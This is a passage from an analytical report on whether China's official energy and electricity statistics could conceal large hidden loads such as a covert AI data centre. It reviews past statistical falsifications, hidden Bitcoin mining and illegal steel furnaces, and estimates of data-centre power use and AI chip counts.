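The energy figures, however, were wrong. The clue was that only coal use had declined. A paper by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, put total energy use in 1999 at 12 per cent below its 1996 peak and coal use at 21 per cent below, while use of electricity, oil and gas had kept growing. Lewis, Fridley and colleagues (2003) attributed the whole decline to a fall in coal burned by final users, mostly in industry.

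Unreported output from small mines explains much of the fall in China's reported coal consumption, which dropped by 17 per cent from 1996 to 2000 and then rose by 55 per cent in four years. *China's Botched Coal Statistics*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in 2006, describes how village and township mines had raised their share of China's coal output from 18 per cent in 1980 to 49 per cent in 1995. In 1997 the central government ordered small mines to close and capped national production, but many of the mines stayed open because the large state mines could not meet demand. According to the paper, local governments that wanted the tax revenue under-reported the coal, a harsher explanation than Wang and Chandler's, which was an honest mistake. Two researchers at the China Energy Research Association estimated that 225 million tonnes of output went unreported in 1999 and 260 million in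 2000.

The NBS's own tables contained the contradiction. In the 2002 yearbook, the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Overall Energy Balance Sheet* showed 1,152 million tce of energy available in 2000 and 1,303 million tce consumed, an impossible shortfall of 151 million tce. The version in the 2009 yearbook, revised after the first economic census, cut that gap to 20 million tce, mainly by raising primary energy output for 2000 from 1,070 to 1,290 million tce. If all of the extra 220 million tce was ordinary coal, it came to about 308 million tonnes, somewhat more than the outside estimate of 260 million.

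Revisions to the statistics removed the reported fall in energy use in stages. In the table below, the 1997 figure comes from the 2001 yearbook of the National Bureau of Statistics of China, and the last energy row adds the further 5.3 per cent that Wang and Chandler report for the second census.

| Version of the figures | 1997 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use, 2001 yearbook | 1,378 million tce | 1,280 million tce (estimate) | −7.1% |
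| Energy use, 2002 yearbook | 1,378 million tce | 1,303 million tce | −5.4% |
| Energy use, 2009 yearbook | 1,378 million tce | 1,386 million tce | +0.5% |
| Energy use after the second census | 1,378 million tce | about 1,459 million tce | +5.9% |
| Electricity use | 1,128 TWh | 1,347 TWh | +19.4% |

A revision of the 1997 figure would change these percentages, but Wang and Chandler found no fall in the revised series either. Even in 2001, the yearbook's decline was little more than half the 12.8 per cent that Rawski had taken from another NBS publication.

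Satellites provide an outside check on China's energy statistics because they can measure the nitrogen dioxide that burning fuel produces over a region. Akimoto, Ohara and colleagues compared such measurements with three sets of Chinese energy figures in *Verification of energy consumption in China during 1996-2330* (2330 is a misprint for 2003). The provinces' figures agreed with the satellite record, though only just within the margin of error. The national totals and the IEA's figures were far too low.

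The revisions removed the most striking part of Rawski's case but did not prove the GDP figures right. If energy use rose by 0.5 to 5.9 per cent while GDP rose by 24.7 per cent, the energy used per yuan of GDP would still have fallen by 15 to 19 per cent in three years, which is fast. Rawski's points about floods, factory output and air travel did not depend on the coal data. Sinton and Fridley (2003), in *Comments on Recent Energy Statistics from China*, reported that some at Goldman Sachs suspected the NBS of smoothing GDP by overstating growth in weak years and understating it in strong ones, which could explain some of the anomalies. Rawski later softened his view somewhat. Clark and colleagues cite a 2008 work by him and Dwight Perkins for the view that Chinese data are generally accurate.

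Electricity would have been a better check at the time. Sinton and Fridley rated electricity output as easy to meter and consumption as only somewhat harder, and they described uncertainty about Chinese energy as "really a story of coal". The 1997 and 2000 editions of the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Consumption of Total Energy and Its Main Varieties by Sector* show that electricity use rose by 19.4 per cent between those years, or about 0.8 per cent for each 1 per cent of official GDP growth. If GDP had grown by only 7 per cent, the top of Rawski's range, electricity use would have grown nearly three times as fast as the economy. If electricity use had grown 1.09 times as fast as GDP, as it did on average from 2005 to 2013, GDP would have risen by about 18 per cent, which is below the official figure but far above Rawski's range.

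### Why officials left electricity alone

Li trusted electricity figures because they record something people pay for. Local officials also had less reason to inflate them than GDP, since GDP growth could win them promotion and higher electricity sales could not. Consistent with this, GDP growth, which had an official target, became unnaturally smooth after 2013, while growth in electricity use, which had none, kept fluctuating.

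These motives can change, as they did when energy targets gave officials a reason to want lower consumption. Once the index became well known after 2010, anyone who wanted to impress investors had a reason to care about electricity figures too, and there have since been reports of tampering with those figures. The San Francisco Fed's *How Severe Is China's Slowdown?* (2019), a summary of the trade study, warns that electricity use and the other indicators come from within China and "could all be subject to manipulation or statistical error".

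The coal statistics of the late 1990s are the nearest precedent for a case in which energy output itself is hidden. After Beijing ordered small mines to close, their owners, and perhaps county governments, wanted to conceal what the mines still produced. Buyers continued to pay for every tonne, which kept their own books and the sellers' accurate, but payment did not make either side report the sales. Well over 200 million tonnes a year went missing from the national accounts.

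Electricity passes through fewer hands than coal from small mines did, and a grid company would find it harder to hide electricity use from its own government than to hide it on the government's behalf. The index was designed to catch officials who overstated growth, and to avoid detection they would have had to report electricity sales that nobody had paid for. A central government with an undeclared AI data centre would want to omit real sales. The data centre would still pay the grid company, and neither would have a reason to complain that the electricity was missing from the national total.

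## Reported cases of falsified figures and hidden electricity use

Most reports of tampering with Chinese electricity figures involve local officials who wanted consumption to look higher than it was. Some reported electricity that nobody had used, while others had firms use electricity just to raise the figures. The closest parallels to a covert data centre are Bitcoin mining and unlicensed steelmaking, two large activities that operators in China hid from the government.

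### False reports

In June 2012 the New York Times reported that local officials were overstating electricity use to disguise an economic slowdown (shortened version in the Taipei Times, 2012). Power company executives told the New York Times that local and provincial officials had forced plant managers not to report the full extent of the slowdown to Beijing. A chief executive in the industry said that officials told managers to report a fall in use as no change (also quoted in The Fiscal Times, *China's Economy Down More Than We Thought*, 2012). Another executive, with access to grid data for Shandong and Jiangsu, said consumption in both provinces had fallen more than 10 per cent in May from a year earlier. An economist with ties to the NBS said that cities and provinces across the country had meanwhile reported flat or slightly rising use. Officials had a clear motive, because 2012 was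 a year of leadership change and they were waiting for promotions.

An NBS spokeswoman said the claim that economic data were overstated was "not rooted in evidence". But according to the economist, officials had begun to ask whether some electricity demand figures were genuine. Neither newspaper reported a result of those inquiries.

Several executives told similar stories, but all were anonymous, and the physical evidence was indirect. Coal stocks at Qinhuangdao, China's main coal port, had reached a record 9.5 million tonnes, which suggested that power stations were burning less. Lelyveld (2012), in *China Data Fraud Spreads*, an analysis for the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, pointed out that overproduction by illegal mines could also have built up the stocks. Derek Scissors of the Heritage Foundation thought the coal was left over from a downturn at the end of 2011. Output from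 the heaviest users of electricity was weak but had not collapsed. In the first five months of 2012, steel output rose by 2.2 per cent and cement by 5 per cent, while flat glass fell by 1.7 per cent. Lelyveld thought it would be hard to prove that the power data were false, because those industries might have adjusted their own figures too.

Shandong and Jiangsu use about a sixth of China's electricity, so reporting no change when consumption in both provinces had fallen by 10 per cent would add about 1.7 percentage points to national growth. The NEA reported growth of 5.2 per cent for May 2012, so the true rate would then have been about 3.5 per cent. The overstatement would have been about 7 TWh a month, equivalent to a constant draw of nearly 10 GW. If the executives were right, local officials could inflate the national total by this much, at least for a while.

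The later figures neither confirm nor refute the story. Official electricity production in June 2012 was exactly the same as in June 2011, as one would expect if managers were reporting falls as zero. But zero growth is an odd figure to publish if the aim was to hide a slowdown, and investors took it as a bad sign. In 2015 the NBS raised its coal figures for 2012 but did not revise its figure for electricity generation that year, so any false entries were either small or never corrected.

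Local governments have admitted to larger falsifications in statistics other than electricity. In 2017 Liaoning, the province whose GDP figures Li Keqiang had called "man-made" a decade earlier, admitted that its cities and counties had invented fiscal revenue. Inner Mongolia admitted in 2018 that it had overstated its industrial output and revenue for 2016, and Tianjin's Binhai district cut its 2016 GDP figure by about a third. These admissions are good evidence because they embarrass the governments that made them.

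The NBS corrects for local exaggeration when it calculates national GDP. Chen, Hsieh and Song (2019) found that tax records pointed to slower growth than the official rate, and concluded that the corrections had been too small since 2008. Local indicators that they thought officials would find harder to manipulate gave a similar result. National GDP can therefore be overstated even if the NBS falsifies nothing itself.

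The Communist Party's anti-corruption commission and a central working group have since published cases themselves. *Just how far are China's local officials going* (Wei, 2026) describes three that they announced in June 2026. Officials in Nanning, the capital of Guangxi, inflated the city's 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan. They put values of up to 500 million yuan on 15 plots of land that the city had earlier given to three state-owned companies for free. The companies paid the city for the land, and the finance department booked the payments as revenue, then returned the money as compensation for expropriation. Officials used one plot 18 times. In Jiuquan, in Gansu province, officials described a landscaping project as flood control to obtain 55.95 million yuan from special treasury bonds. The third case, from Zhejiang, involved hidden local government debt.

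There is little reason to doubt these findings, because Beijing announced them against its own officials. However, the inspectors chose them as typical examples and did not say how many others there were. None involves electricity. Like the staged consumption of 2020, the payments in the Nanning case really took place, and a bank statement would have confirmed every one.

### Staged consumption

In February 2020, as the first wave of Covid-19 receded, Beijing wanted factories to reopen and judged the provinces partly by how much electricity their businesses used. Some local governments set electricity targets for firms or district officials. *Lights Are On but No One's Working* (2020), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, found that firms met the targets by running machines with nobody at work.

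In Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, corporate electricity use was supposed to reach 75 per cent of its 8 January, pre-lockdown level on 29 February and 90 per cent by 10 March. A civil servant in one district told Caixin that plants had been instructed to leave equipment idling all day, and offices to keep their computers and air conditioners on. The civil servant estimated that only 40 per cent of business in one industrial park had really resumed. If power use had been proportional to activity, the park would have had to waste nearly half of its electricity to reach 75 per cent. The real share was probably smaller, because a half-empty factory uses more than half its normal power. A company in Wenzhou, also in Zhejiang, confirmed that its target was half its earlier consumption and that it ran its air conditioners all day to meet it.

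The government was subsidizing electricity at the time, so the waste cost firms little, and the civil servant said many companies would rather spend a small amount on power than annoy local officials. Caixin's shorter account, *Chinese Firms Are Leaving Lights and Equipment Running to Boost Recovery Figures* (Yuan and Li 2020), called leaving the lights on "a smart career move" in parts of China.

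This is better evidence than the 2012 story, although the most important source was again anonymous. Caixin checked the civil servant's account with people at three companies in the district. One had seen the instruction in several corporate chat groups. Another had received it, but the company had already been back to normal for some time. An executive at the third, which was running at about a fifth of capacity, had not heard of any target, so the order evidently did not reach everyone. *China's Industrial Reboot Runs Into the Global Coronavirus Shock*, a Bloomberg article carried by BloombergQuint, separately reported that at least three cities in Zhejiang had set such targets. According to a news report reposted by Energy Bulletin, the Taizhou Daily, a local newspaper in the province, criticized officials on its front page for a narrow focus of this kind, which a Chinese newspaper would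 be unlikely to do if the practice did not exist.

Caixin also found outright false reporting in Botou, a small industrial city south of Beijing. The head of a factory there said the local government had reported it as open while still forbidding it to produce. He said officials had asked him to overstate how many employees were back and had coached workers to lie if inspectors phoned. The Botou government replied that at least 228 firms had resumed business and that some might have registered before they were ready to start.

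In the Zhejiang cases the electricity data were correct, but officials in Beijing drew the wrong conclusion from them. Power stations generated the electricity, meters recorded it, and somebody paid the bill. Cross-checks would also have found nothing wrong. Bloomberg noted at the time that the amount of coal burned for power was climbing back towards its normal level, and some of that coal was running empty factories. Staged use can only add to total consumption, so it cannot hide a data centre's electricity use.

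### Bitcoin mining after the ban

Bitcoin miners are computers that compete to earn new coins by guessing answers to a mathematical puzzle. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s), where an exahash is a billion billion guesses. A machine's efficiency is the energy it uses for a trillion guesses, in joules per terahash (J/TH). Multiplying hashrate by efficiency gives the power used, so 100 EH/s on machines that need 20 J/TH draws 2 GW.

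China was the centre of Bitcoin mining until its government banned it in June 2021. Mellor (2021), in *Is China's Bitcoin crackdown cutting mining's emissions—or shifting them somewhere else?*, estimated that China mined around two-thirds of the world's Bitcoin in 2020, using about 86 TWh of electricity, an average of 9.8 GW.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) uses data from mining pools, companies that combine the work of many miners and share out the earnings. A pool can tell roughly where its miners are from their internet connections. In these data, China's hashrate dropped to zero in July and August 2021, then rose to 30.47 EH/s in September, or 22.29 per cent of the world total.

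The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could find or build hidden sites on that scale within a month. They thought it more likely that many had never stopped. They thought these miners had sent their traffic through foreign servers while the ban was new, then later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. The same data placed 3.06 per cent of world mining in Germany and 1.97 per cent in Ireland, though the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. For two months, the best outside measurement put Chinese mining at zero, though machines drawing a gigawatt or more were probably running.

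The centre does not give Chinese miners' power use after the ban, but its later work allows an estimate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), a survey of mining firms, gives efficiency in June 2024 as 28.2 J/TH, a 24 per cent improvement in a year. Machines in 2023 therefore needed at least 35 J/TH, and those of 2021 and early 2022 needed more, so 35 J/TH gives a lower limit for the early years in the table below. For recent years, TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) reports a preliminary Cambridge figure of 190 TWh a year for the whole network in December 2025. That is 21.7 GW, or about 20 J/TH at the hashrate of the time. The lower end of each recent range assumes Chinese miners' machines were of average efficiency, and the upper end assumes the 28.2 J/TH of 2024, since hidden miners may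 well use older equipment.

The recent shares come from the *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* by Hashrate Index, a data service of the mining company Luxor. The first is from the 2025 update, and the latest is from Philpot's 2026 update.

| Period | China's share of world mining | China's hashrate | Estimated power | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About two-thirds | – | 9.8 GW | Mellor |
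| July–August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Reported as zero | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30.5 EH/s | At least 1.1 GW | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | About 40 EH/s | At least 1.4 GW | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Q4 2025 | 14.1% | About 145 EH/s | 3.0–4.1 GW | Hashrate Index |
| Q1 2026 | 11.7% | About 125 EH/s | 2.5–3.5 GW | Philpot |
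| Q3 2026 | 12.2% | About 115 EH/s | 2.3–3.2 GW | Philpot |

The figures for 2025 and 2026 are less reliable than those for 2021 and 2022. Luxor's quarterly posts give a rounded estimate for each country without explaining its method. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance has not updated its map since January 2022, and its survey collected no hashrate data from China. The centre cites some reports that mining there continues on a much smaller scale and others that China still has a meaningful share. If Luxor's estimates are roughly right, hidden miners in China now use more electricity than they did six months after the ban, although their share of the world total has fallen.

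The authorities do find some hidden bitcoin mines. After shutdowns in Xinjiang in December 2025, about 400,000 machines went offline, according to Philpot, and China's estimated hashrate fell by 20 EH/s. That is only 50 terahashes a second per machine, so either the machines were old, some soon restarted elsewhere, or one of the two numbers is wrong. At a typical 3 kilowatts each, 400,000 machines would draw about 1.2 GW. Philpot does not explain how officials located the machines.

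### Whether the mines appear in the electricity totals

The published total probably includes some, but not all, of the electricity used by cryptocurrency miners. If a miner rents a factory and pays the bill in the factory's name, the electricity is included under the wrong industry. Stolen power is also included, as line losses. Only electricity that bypasses the grid and goes unreported is missing altogether. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance named off-grid electricity as one of the main ways underground miners avoid detection, along with keeping their sites small and scattered.

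A state could use the same method, and Venezuela is a precedent. According to Philpot, its government bans private mining but runs most of the country's mining itself, on electricity that the national grid cannot use. These sources contain no comparable report about China.

Mining on this scale would be hard to detect even in complete consumption totals. The estimate for Q3 2026 is equivalent to 20 to 28 TWh a year, or 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of China's 2025 consumption. The 2021 shutdown was bigger, but if all 9.8 GW had stopped at once, monthly consumption would have dropped by about 7 TWh, less than 1 per cent of China's current monthly use. Monthly growth can swing by far more than that without a ban, as it did in October 2026. Someone who knew the date of the ban could look for a dip, but the dip alone would not have been enough to discover the industry.

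Outsiders could estimate hidden Bitcoin mining because the network publishes enough data to calculate the world's total hashrate, and mining pools supplied location data. AI data centres have no such public count, but they are harder to scatter. TheEnergyMag points out that mining machines can run in basic buildings and tolerate interruptions, while AI servers generally need better networks and cooling and more reliable power. The survival of Bitcoin mining in China is therefore good evidence that a few gigawatts spread across many small sites can escape a government that is looking for them, but weaker evidence that a single 1 GW site could.

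### Unlicensed steel furnaces

China's hidden steel industry was older and probably used more electricity. Small producers melted scrap in induction furnaces, which heat metal with an electric current, to make cheap construction steel called *ditiaogang*. Their output and scrap use were missing from the figures that steelmakers' associations and government ministries collected. The Bureau of International Recycling, a trade federation, estimated that the furnaces melted around 60 million tonnes of scrap in 2016 (Recycling Today and Recycling Magazine, 2018).

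The federation discovered the omission while preparing its yearly statistics, when it investigated a jump in China's recorded scrap use in 2017. It traced the jump to the furnace closures, after which licensed steelmakers took most of the 60 million tonnes of scrap that the furnaces no longer bought. Much of the apparent boom in scrap recycling in the official series was therefore scrap that had moved from uncounted furnaces to counted ones. Growth in the official coal figures had likewise partly reflected small users that the NBS had not counted before.

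The sources disagree about the size of the industry. Yicai Global's *China's Scrap Steel Exports Skyrocketed Last Year After Ditiaogang Ban* reports that the ban cut production by 140 million tonnes, while *Steel Industry Analysis*, from the Chinese metals data firm SMM, reports that 115 million tonnes of capacity were eliminated. Furnaces cannot produce more than their capacity, and 60 million tonnes of scrap makes no more than about 60 million tonnes of steel, so the 140 million figure probably refers to capacity, including idle furnaces.

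None of these sources covers electricity use, but it can be estimated from steel output. An induction furnace typically needs 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours to melt a tonne of steel. Melting 60 million tonnes a year would therefore take 30 to 36 TWh, equivalent to a constant draw of 3.4 to 4.1 GW. If the furnaces produced 140 million tonnes, the draw would be 8 to 10 GW.

Grid companies must have known about much of this. S&P Global (2017) describes Hongtai Steel, a Jiangsu producer whose ten induction furnaces could make 2 million tonnes a year. At full output they would have drawn 115 to 135 megawatts, as much as a fairly large data centre. A company cannot take that much power from the grid without the grid company knowing, and a private power station of that size would also be hard to miss. Most of the furnaces' electricity was therefore probably metered and included in the national total,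 even though their steel was not in the output figures. An analyst could in principle have noticed that China used slightly more power per tonne of recorded steel than its steelworks needed, but the difference was about half of one per cent of national consumption and would have been hard to distinguish from the electricity that other metal industries used.

On 13 January 2017 the industry ministry banned sales of scrap to operators of induction furnaces. Six days later Beijing ordered the provinces to search for illegal steel and coal companies and send lists of them to central agencies. Jiangsu announced on 8 February that Hongtai had sealed its furnaces and would dismantle them by the end of the month. The national deadline was 30 June. Earlier measures against the same furnaces had failed, according to S&P Global. Provinces that could list illegal furnaces within months had probably known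 where many of them were, but local officials had not wanted to close them.

Miners and illegal steelmakers were hiding from Beijing, which could order grid companies, provincial governments and the police to find them. A central government running its own covert data centre would not order such a search.

### Countermeasures

The main defence against invented figures has been the online system through which large firms have reported since 2012. According to Lelyveld, officials evaded it within months. In April 2012 Ma Jiantang, then head of the NBS, said officials were ordering companies to submit inflated production and profit figures. A Chinese newspaper, the 21st Century Business Herald, found officials pressing firms to file figures that would "converge" with earlier exaggerations. Even when officials can no longer alter a company's return, they can still pressure the company because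 it depends on the local government for land and permits.

In September 2024, China's legislature amended the Statistics Law and raised the maximum fine for a false return from 200,000 to 500,000 yuan. The party's discipline inspectors can also end an official's career, which is probably a stronger deterrent than a fine the official does not personally pay.

There is little evidence that any of these measures work. Direct reporting did not stop false returns in its first year. The 2024 frauds that the inspectors announced in 2026 are not a test of the NBS's reporting platform, because they involved local budgets and bonds, which do not pass through it. Counting the published cases would not help either, because the number rises both when officials cheat more and when inspectors look harder. The NBS can check the electricity use that companies report against the grid company's sales records,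 but this would not catch a grid company that was itself under pressure, as the executives described in 2012.

The record includes only the cases that somebody exposed, a bias that enforcement cannot remove. Journalists exposed the false reports of 2012 and the staged consumption of 2020 because insiders talked to them. Mining pools revealed the hidden miners, and a trade federation traced the missing scrap only after the government had closed the furnaces. Nobody discovered any of these cases by examining China's published electricity totals.

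Almost all of the culprits were local officials or private firms. The one direct accusation against the national authorities came from Scissors, who told Radio Free Asia in 2012 that the electricity figures were "definitely being falsified". He argued that the NBS smooths GDP growth and would have to adjust the electricity figures to match. He offered no document or witness, and later data do not fit his argument well, because growth in electricity use never became as smooth as GDP growth. None of the known cases shows the central government falsifying the national electricity total.

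## What official figures and independent estimates say about data centres

Data centres use a small part of China's electricity, and the official figures cover only some of them. The closest official category is internet data services, which used 89.2 TWh from January to October 2026, 40.8 per cent more than in the same period of 2025, according to the NEA's October release. That is 1.0 per cent of national consumption and an average draw of 12.2 GW. In October alone the category used 9.9 TWh, an average draw of 13.3 GW, and year-on-year growth had slowed to 34.7 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026).

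Those growth rates imply 63.4 TWh for the first ten months of 2025 and 7.35 TWh for October 2025. If use in November and December each matched October's, the category used about 78 TWh in 2025. Its ten-month total rose by 25.9 TWh from 2025 to 2026, or 8 per cent of the growth in China's total electricity use.

The series doesn't measure AI. Many of the computers in the category do ordinary work such as storing files and running websites, and some AI chips are in buildings counted under other categories.

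### What the category covers

The NEA's release does not define internet data services, but the name matches class 6450 in China's national industry classification standard, the NBS's *国民经济行业分类* (2017). The class covers big-data processing, cloud storage, cloud computing and similar services that use internet technology. Another NBS classification uses the same description but adds blockchain. If the NEA follows the standard, the series should include companies that rent out computing power over the internet.

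The standard sorts firms by what they sell, not the equipment they use. A unit with several lines of business belongs to the class of the line that produces the largest share of its value added. Work it does only for itself doesn't affect its class, so a bank's server room counts as banking however many AI chips it contains. The table below applies these rules to some typical sites.

| Site | Likely class in the standard |
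|---|---|
| Cloud provider's data centre | Internet data services (6450) |
| Building where customers keep their own servers | Information processing and storage support (6550) |
| Telecom operator's data centre | Telecommunications (631) |
| Servers that run a firm's own search engine or online shop | Internet search (6421) or internet platforms (643) |
| University's computing cluster | Higher education (834) |
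| Ministry's server room | State administration (922) |
| Military computing centre | None |

The standard has no separate class for the armed forces, but the national total does not exclude them, so a military site's electricity should still appear in it, probably under a civilian heading.

The series can also grow without any new machines being switched on, because the rules classify each company in a corporate group separately. If an online retailer moves its servers into a subsidiary that sells cloud services, their electricity use moves from internet platforms to internet data services. Such changes may account for some of the 40.8 per cent growth, but the published figures don't show how much. In 2025, according to S&P Global, electricity use in all IT-related industries grew by 17 per cent, while internet data services in the province of Guizhou grew by 95 per cent. Huawei Cloud's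 data centre there used 56.9 per cent more electricity than the year before, so some of the increase was certainly real.

Grid companies may also have trouble telling which customers are data centres. Wang, Han and Wei (2025) explain in *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* that several agencies oversee data-centre projects in China and often leave the grid companies out of early planning. The grid company usually becomes involved when a site needs a connection, and has to rely on the power demand the operator declares. It rarely learns how many server racks the building holds or how the operator cools them. Where a small data centre shares a meter with offices, the grid company can't measure its use separately.

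### Estimates for all data centres

Estimates intended to cover every data centre in China are mostly higher than the official series, and they differ from one another. Ye (2025) collected the main ones in *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, an article for the climate website Carbon Brief. The table adds the internet data services series for comparison.

| Year | TWh | Source |
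|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 200 | China Daily, a state newspaper, in a 2021 report that the State Council reposted |
| 2022 | 77 | Later government figure |
| 2024 | 100 | IEA |
| 2025 | 150–200 | Later government figure |
| 2025 | 200 | Goldman Sachs, reported by Bloomberg |
| 2025 | About 78 | Internet data services only, calculated from the NEA's growth rates |
| January–October 2026 | 89.2 | Internet data services only, NEA |

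The first two rows cannot both be right for the same set of buildings, because data centres did not cut their electricity use by 60 per cent during two years of expansion. The 2020 figure is more doubtful. Wang and colleagues report that estimates of global data-centre use in 2020 ranged from 196 to 1,200 TWh, so the newspaper's figure for China alone was higher than the lowest global estimate.

Most of these estimates multiply several uncertain numbers. Analysts start with the number of server racks, then assume how full the racks are, how hard the machines work and how much extra power goes on cooling. They express that extra power through power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total power divided by the power its computers use, which ranges from about 1.1 at the best large sites to over 2.0 at small ones. A building with room for servers that draw 10 megawatts would use 3.3 megawatts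 if they ran at 30 per cent of that and the PUE was 1.1, but 14 megawatts at 70 per cent and a PUE of 2.0. Analysts who start from server sales have a similar problem, because many servers sit idle or have been scrapped. Operators under pressure to save energy also have a reason to under-report their consumption.

For 2025, differences in definition can be roughly separated from uncertainty about actual use. The IEA expected data centres' electricity use in China to double between 2024 and 2027, which means growth of about 26 per cent a year. Its newer report, summarized in the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, gives worldwide growth of 17 per cent. Applying these two rates to the IEA's 2024 figure of 100 TWh gives 117 to 126 TWh for China in 2025.

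The lowest estimate for all data centres in 2025 is therefore about 117 TWh, 39 TWh more than internet data services used. At least that much of the difference, about a third of the spread, comes from definition, because the official series leaves out telecom operators, hosting firms and companies' own server rooms. The remaining 83 TWh, between 117 and 200, is disagreement about how much those other sites use, and nobody outside the grid companies has good enough data to settle it. The higher estimates may also include telecom networks, which would make the share due to definition larger.

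Forecasts differ as widely. The government figures imply consumption of 400 TWh in 2030, while Goldman Sachs forecasts almost 600 TWh. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects about 275 TWh, an increase of about 175 TWh from 2024. In 2025 the IEA also estimated that data centres had accounted for 3 per cent of the growth in China's electricity demand since 2022, and that their share might rise to 6 per cent by 2027. Internet data services alone accounted for 8 per cent of growth in the first ten months of 2026, so the 6 per cent forecast now looks low, unless much of the category's growth came from reclassified firms.

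### Counting China's AI chips

Analysts can also estimate the AI load by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one uses. They express the number in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s (data-centre chips from the American company Nvidia) that would have the same peak computing power. In 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates, both of about 2.8 million. The first, in Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds up the chips from each source of supply.

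| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled past US export controls | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The rented chips use electricity in Malaysia and other countries, so only about 1.8 million H100-equivalents draw power from China's grid. The smuggling estimate is sensitive to individual cases. Zakaria raised the 2025 figure from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single plot to sell 2.6 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China.

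The second estimate, by ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino, starts from the work the chips do. He estimated that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and similar services need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 per cent of the time, so the services need about 431,000 installed. He added 128,000 for training new models, for a minimum of about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because many are in transit, in reserve or in clusters that are still starting up. Dividing the minimum by 20 per cent gives a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

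The match between the two totals is weaker support than it seems, because Corvino apparently allowed for idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes idle chips. On his figures, an average of 237,000 chips are working at any moment, plus about 34,000 for training (298 million chip-hours a year divided by 8,760 hours). Dividing that 271,000 by 20 per cent gives about 1.4 million, half his total. Dividing it by 10 per cent, the bottom of his range, gives 2.7 million, so the result depends almost entirely on a percentage that nobody has measured.

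Sales data from the research group Epoch AI also support a lower total. ChinaTalk's figures for legal foreign purchases, which come from Epoch AI, add up to about 463,000 H100-equivalents. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker, had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C and 600,000 Ascend 910B chips by the end of March 2026. One 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100 and one 910B about a third, so these come to about 890,000 H100-equivalents. In total, Epoch AI can trace about 1.35 million H100-equivalents through sales. This is a minimum, since it leaves out smuggled chips and chips from Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals.

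China's industry ministry has put the country's AI computing power at 1,882 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* compared this with the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. The headline comparison is misleading because China has stopped submitting its best machines to the ranking, and because the ministry counts low-precision calculations, which suit AI, while the Top500 counts high-precision ones. The article converts the ministry's figure to the Top500's standard and gets between 120 and 230 exaflops.

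The ministry's figure of 1,882 exaflops can be checked against estimates of chip numbers. Chinese agencies usually count AI computing in 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can do about one petaflop (a thousandth of an exaflop) at that precision. If the ministry did the same, its figure equals about 1.9 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million chips in China. If it counted in 8-bit numbers, the figure equals only about 0.95 million. The ministry's total is also a rated capacity, so it includes idle machines. The comparison therefore supports the official total only to within about a factor of two.

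### Huawei's site at Horinger

Outsiders can sometimes estimate the power of a single site directly. Epoch AI studied Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which it considers one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye bought detailed satellite images and used the type, size and number of cooling units on the roofs to work out how much heat each building can shed. Nearly all the power that computers use turns into heat, so this also indicates how much power the computers can draw.

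Four buildings had dense cooling equipment and together had room for 286 megawatts of computers. The researchers left out a third zone with very few cooling towers, because AI servers use at least ten times as much power in the same space as typical servers and so need more cooling. They judged that three of the four buildings were running. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the tower fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan turns while the satellite is taking the picture. The researchers expected the fourth building to start by December 2026.

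The estimate of the chips inside is based on when each building opened and what Huawei was selling about four months earlier. The three buildings in operation would hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

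If all four buildings ran at capacity with a PUE of 1.25, China's target for large data centres, they would draw about 360 megawatts, or 3 per cent of the draw of internet data services. Horinger's electricity may well be counted in that category, since Huawei sells cloud services, but the published total is not enough to confirm this.

### How much power the chips use

An H100 server with eight chips draws a little over 10 kW at full load, or about 1.3 kW a chip before cooling. At that rate, ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents would mean a draw of 3.6 GW, or 32 TWh a year. This calculation needs several corrections.

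The chips in China are, on average, less efficient than H100s. Epoch AI reports that export controls have left Huawei with older manufacturing processes, which produce chips that use more energy for each calculation. If the four buildings at Horinger are the same size, the three running ones have 215 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 2.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, twice the figure for an actual H100. Epoch AI calculated the number of chips from the power capacity, so this ratio partly reflects its assumptions.

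The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the export rules, causes a similar error. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But an H20 can draw 400 watts, compared with 700 watts for an H100, so the H100-equivalent count greatly understates their electricity use. The table below adds the corrections one at a time.

| Assumption | Average draw | Per year |
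|---|---|---|
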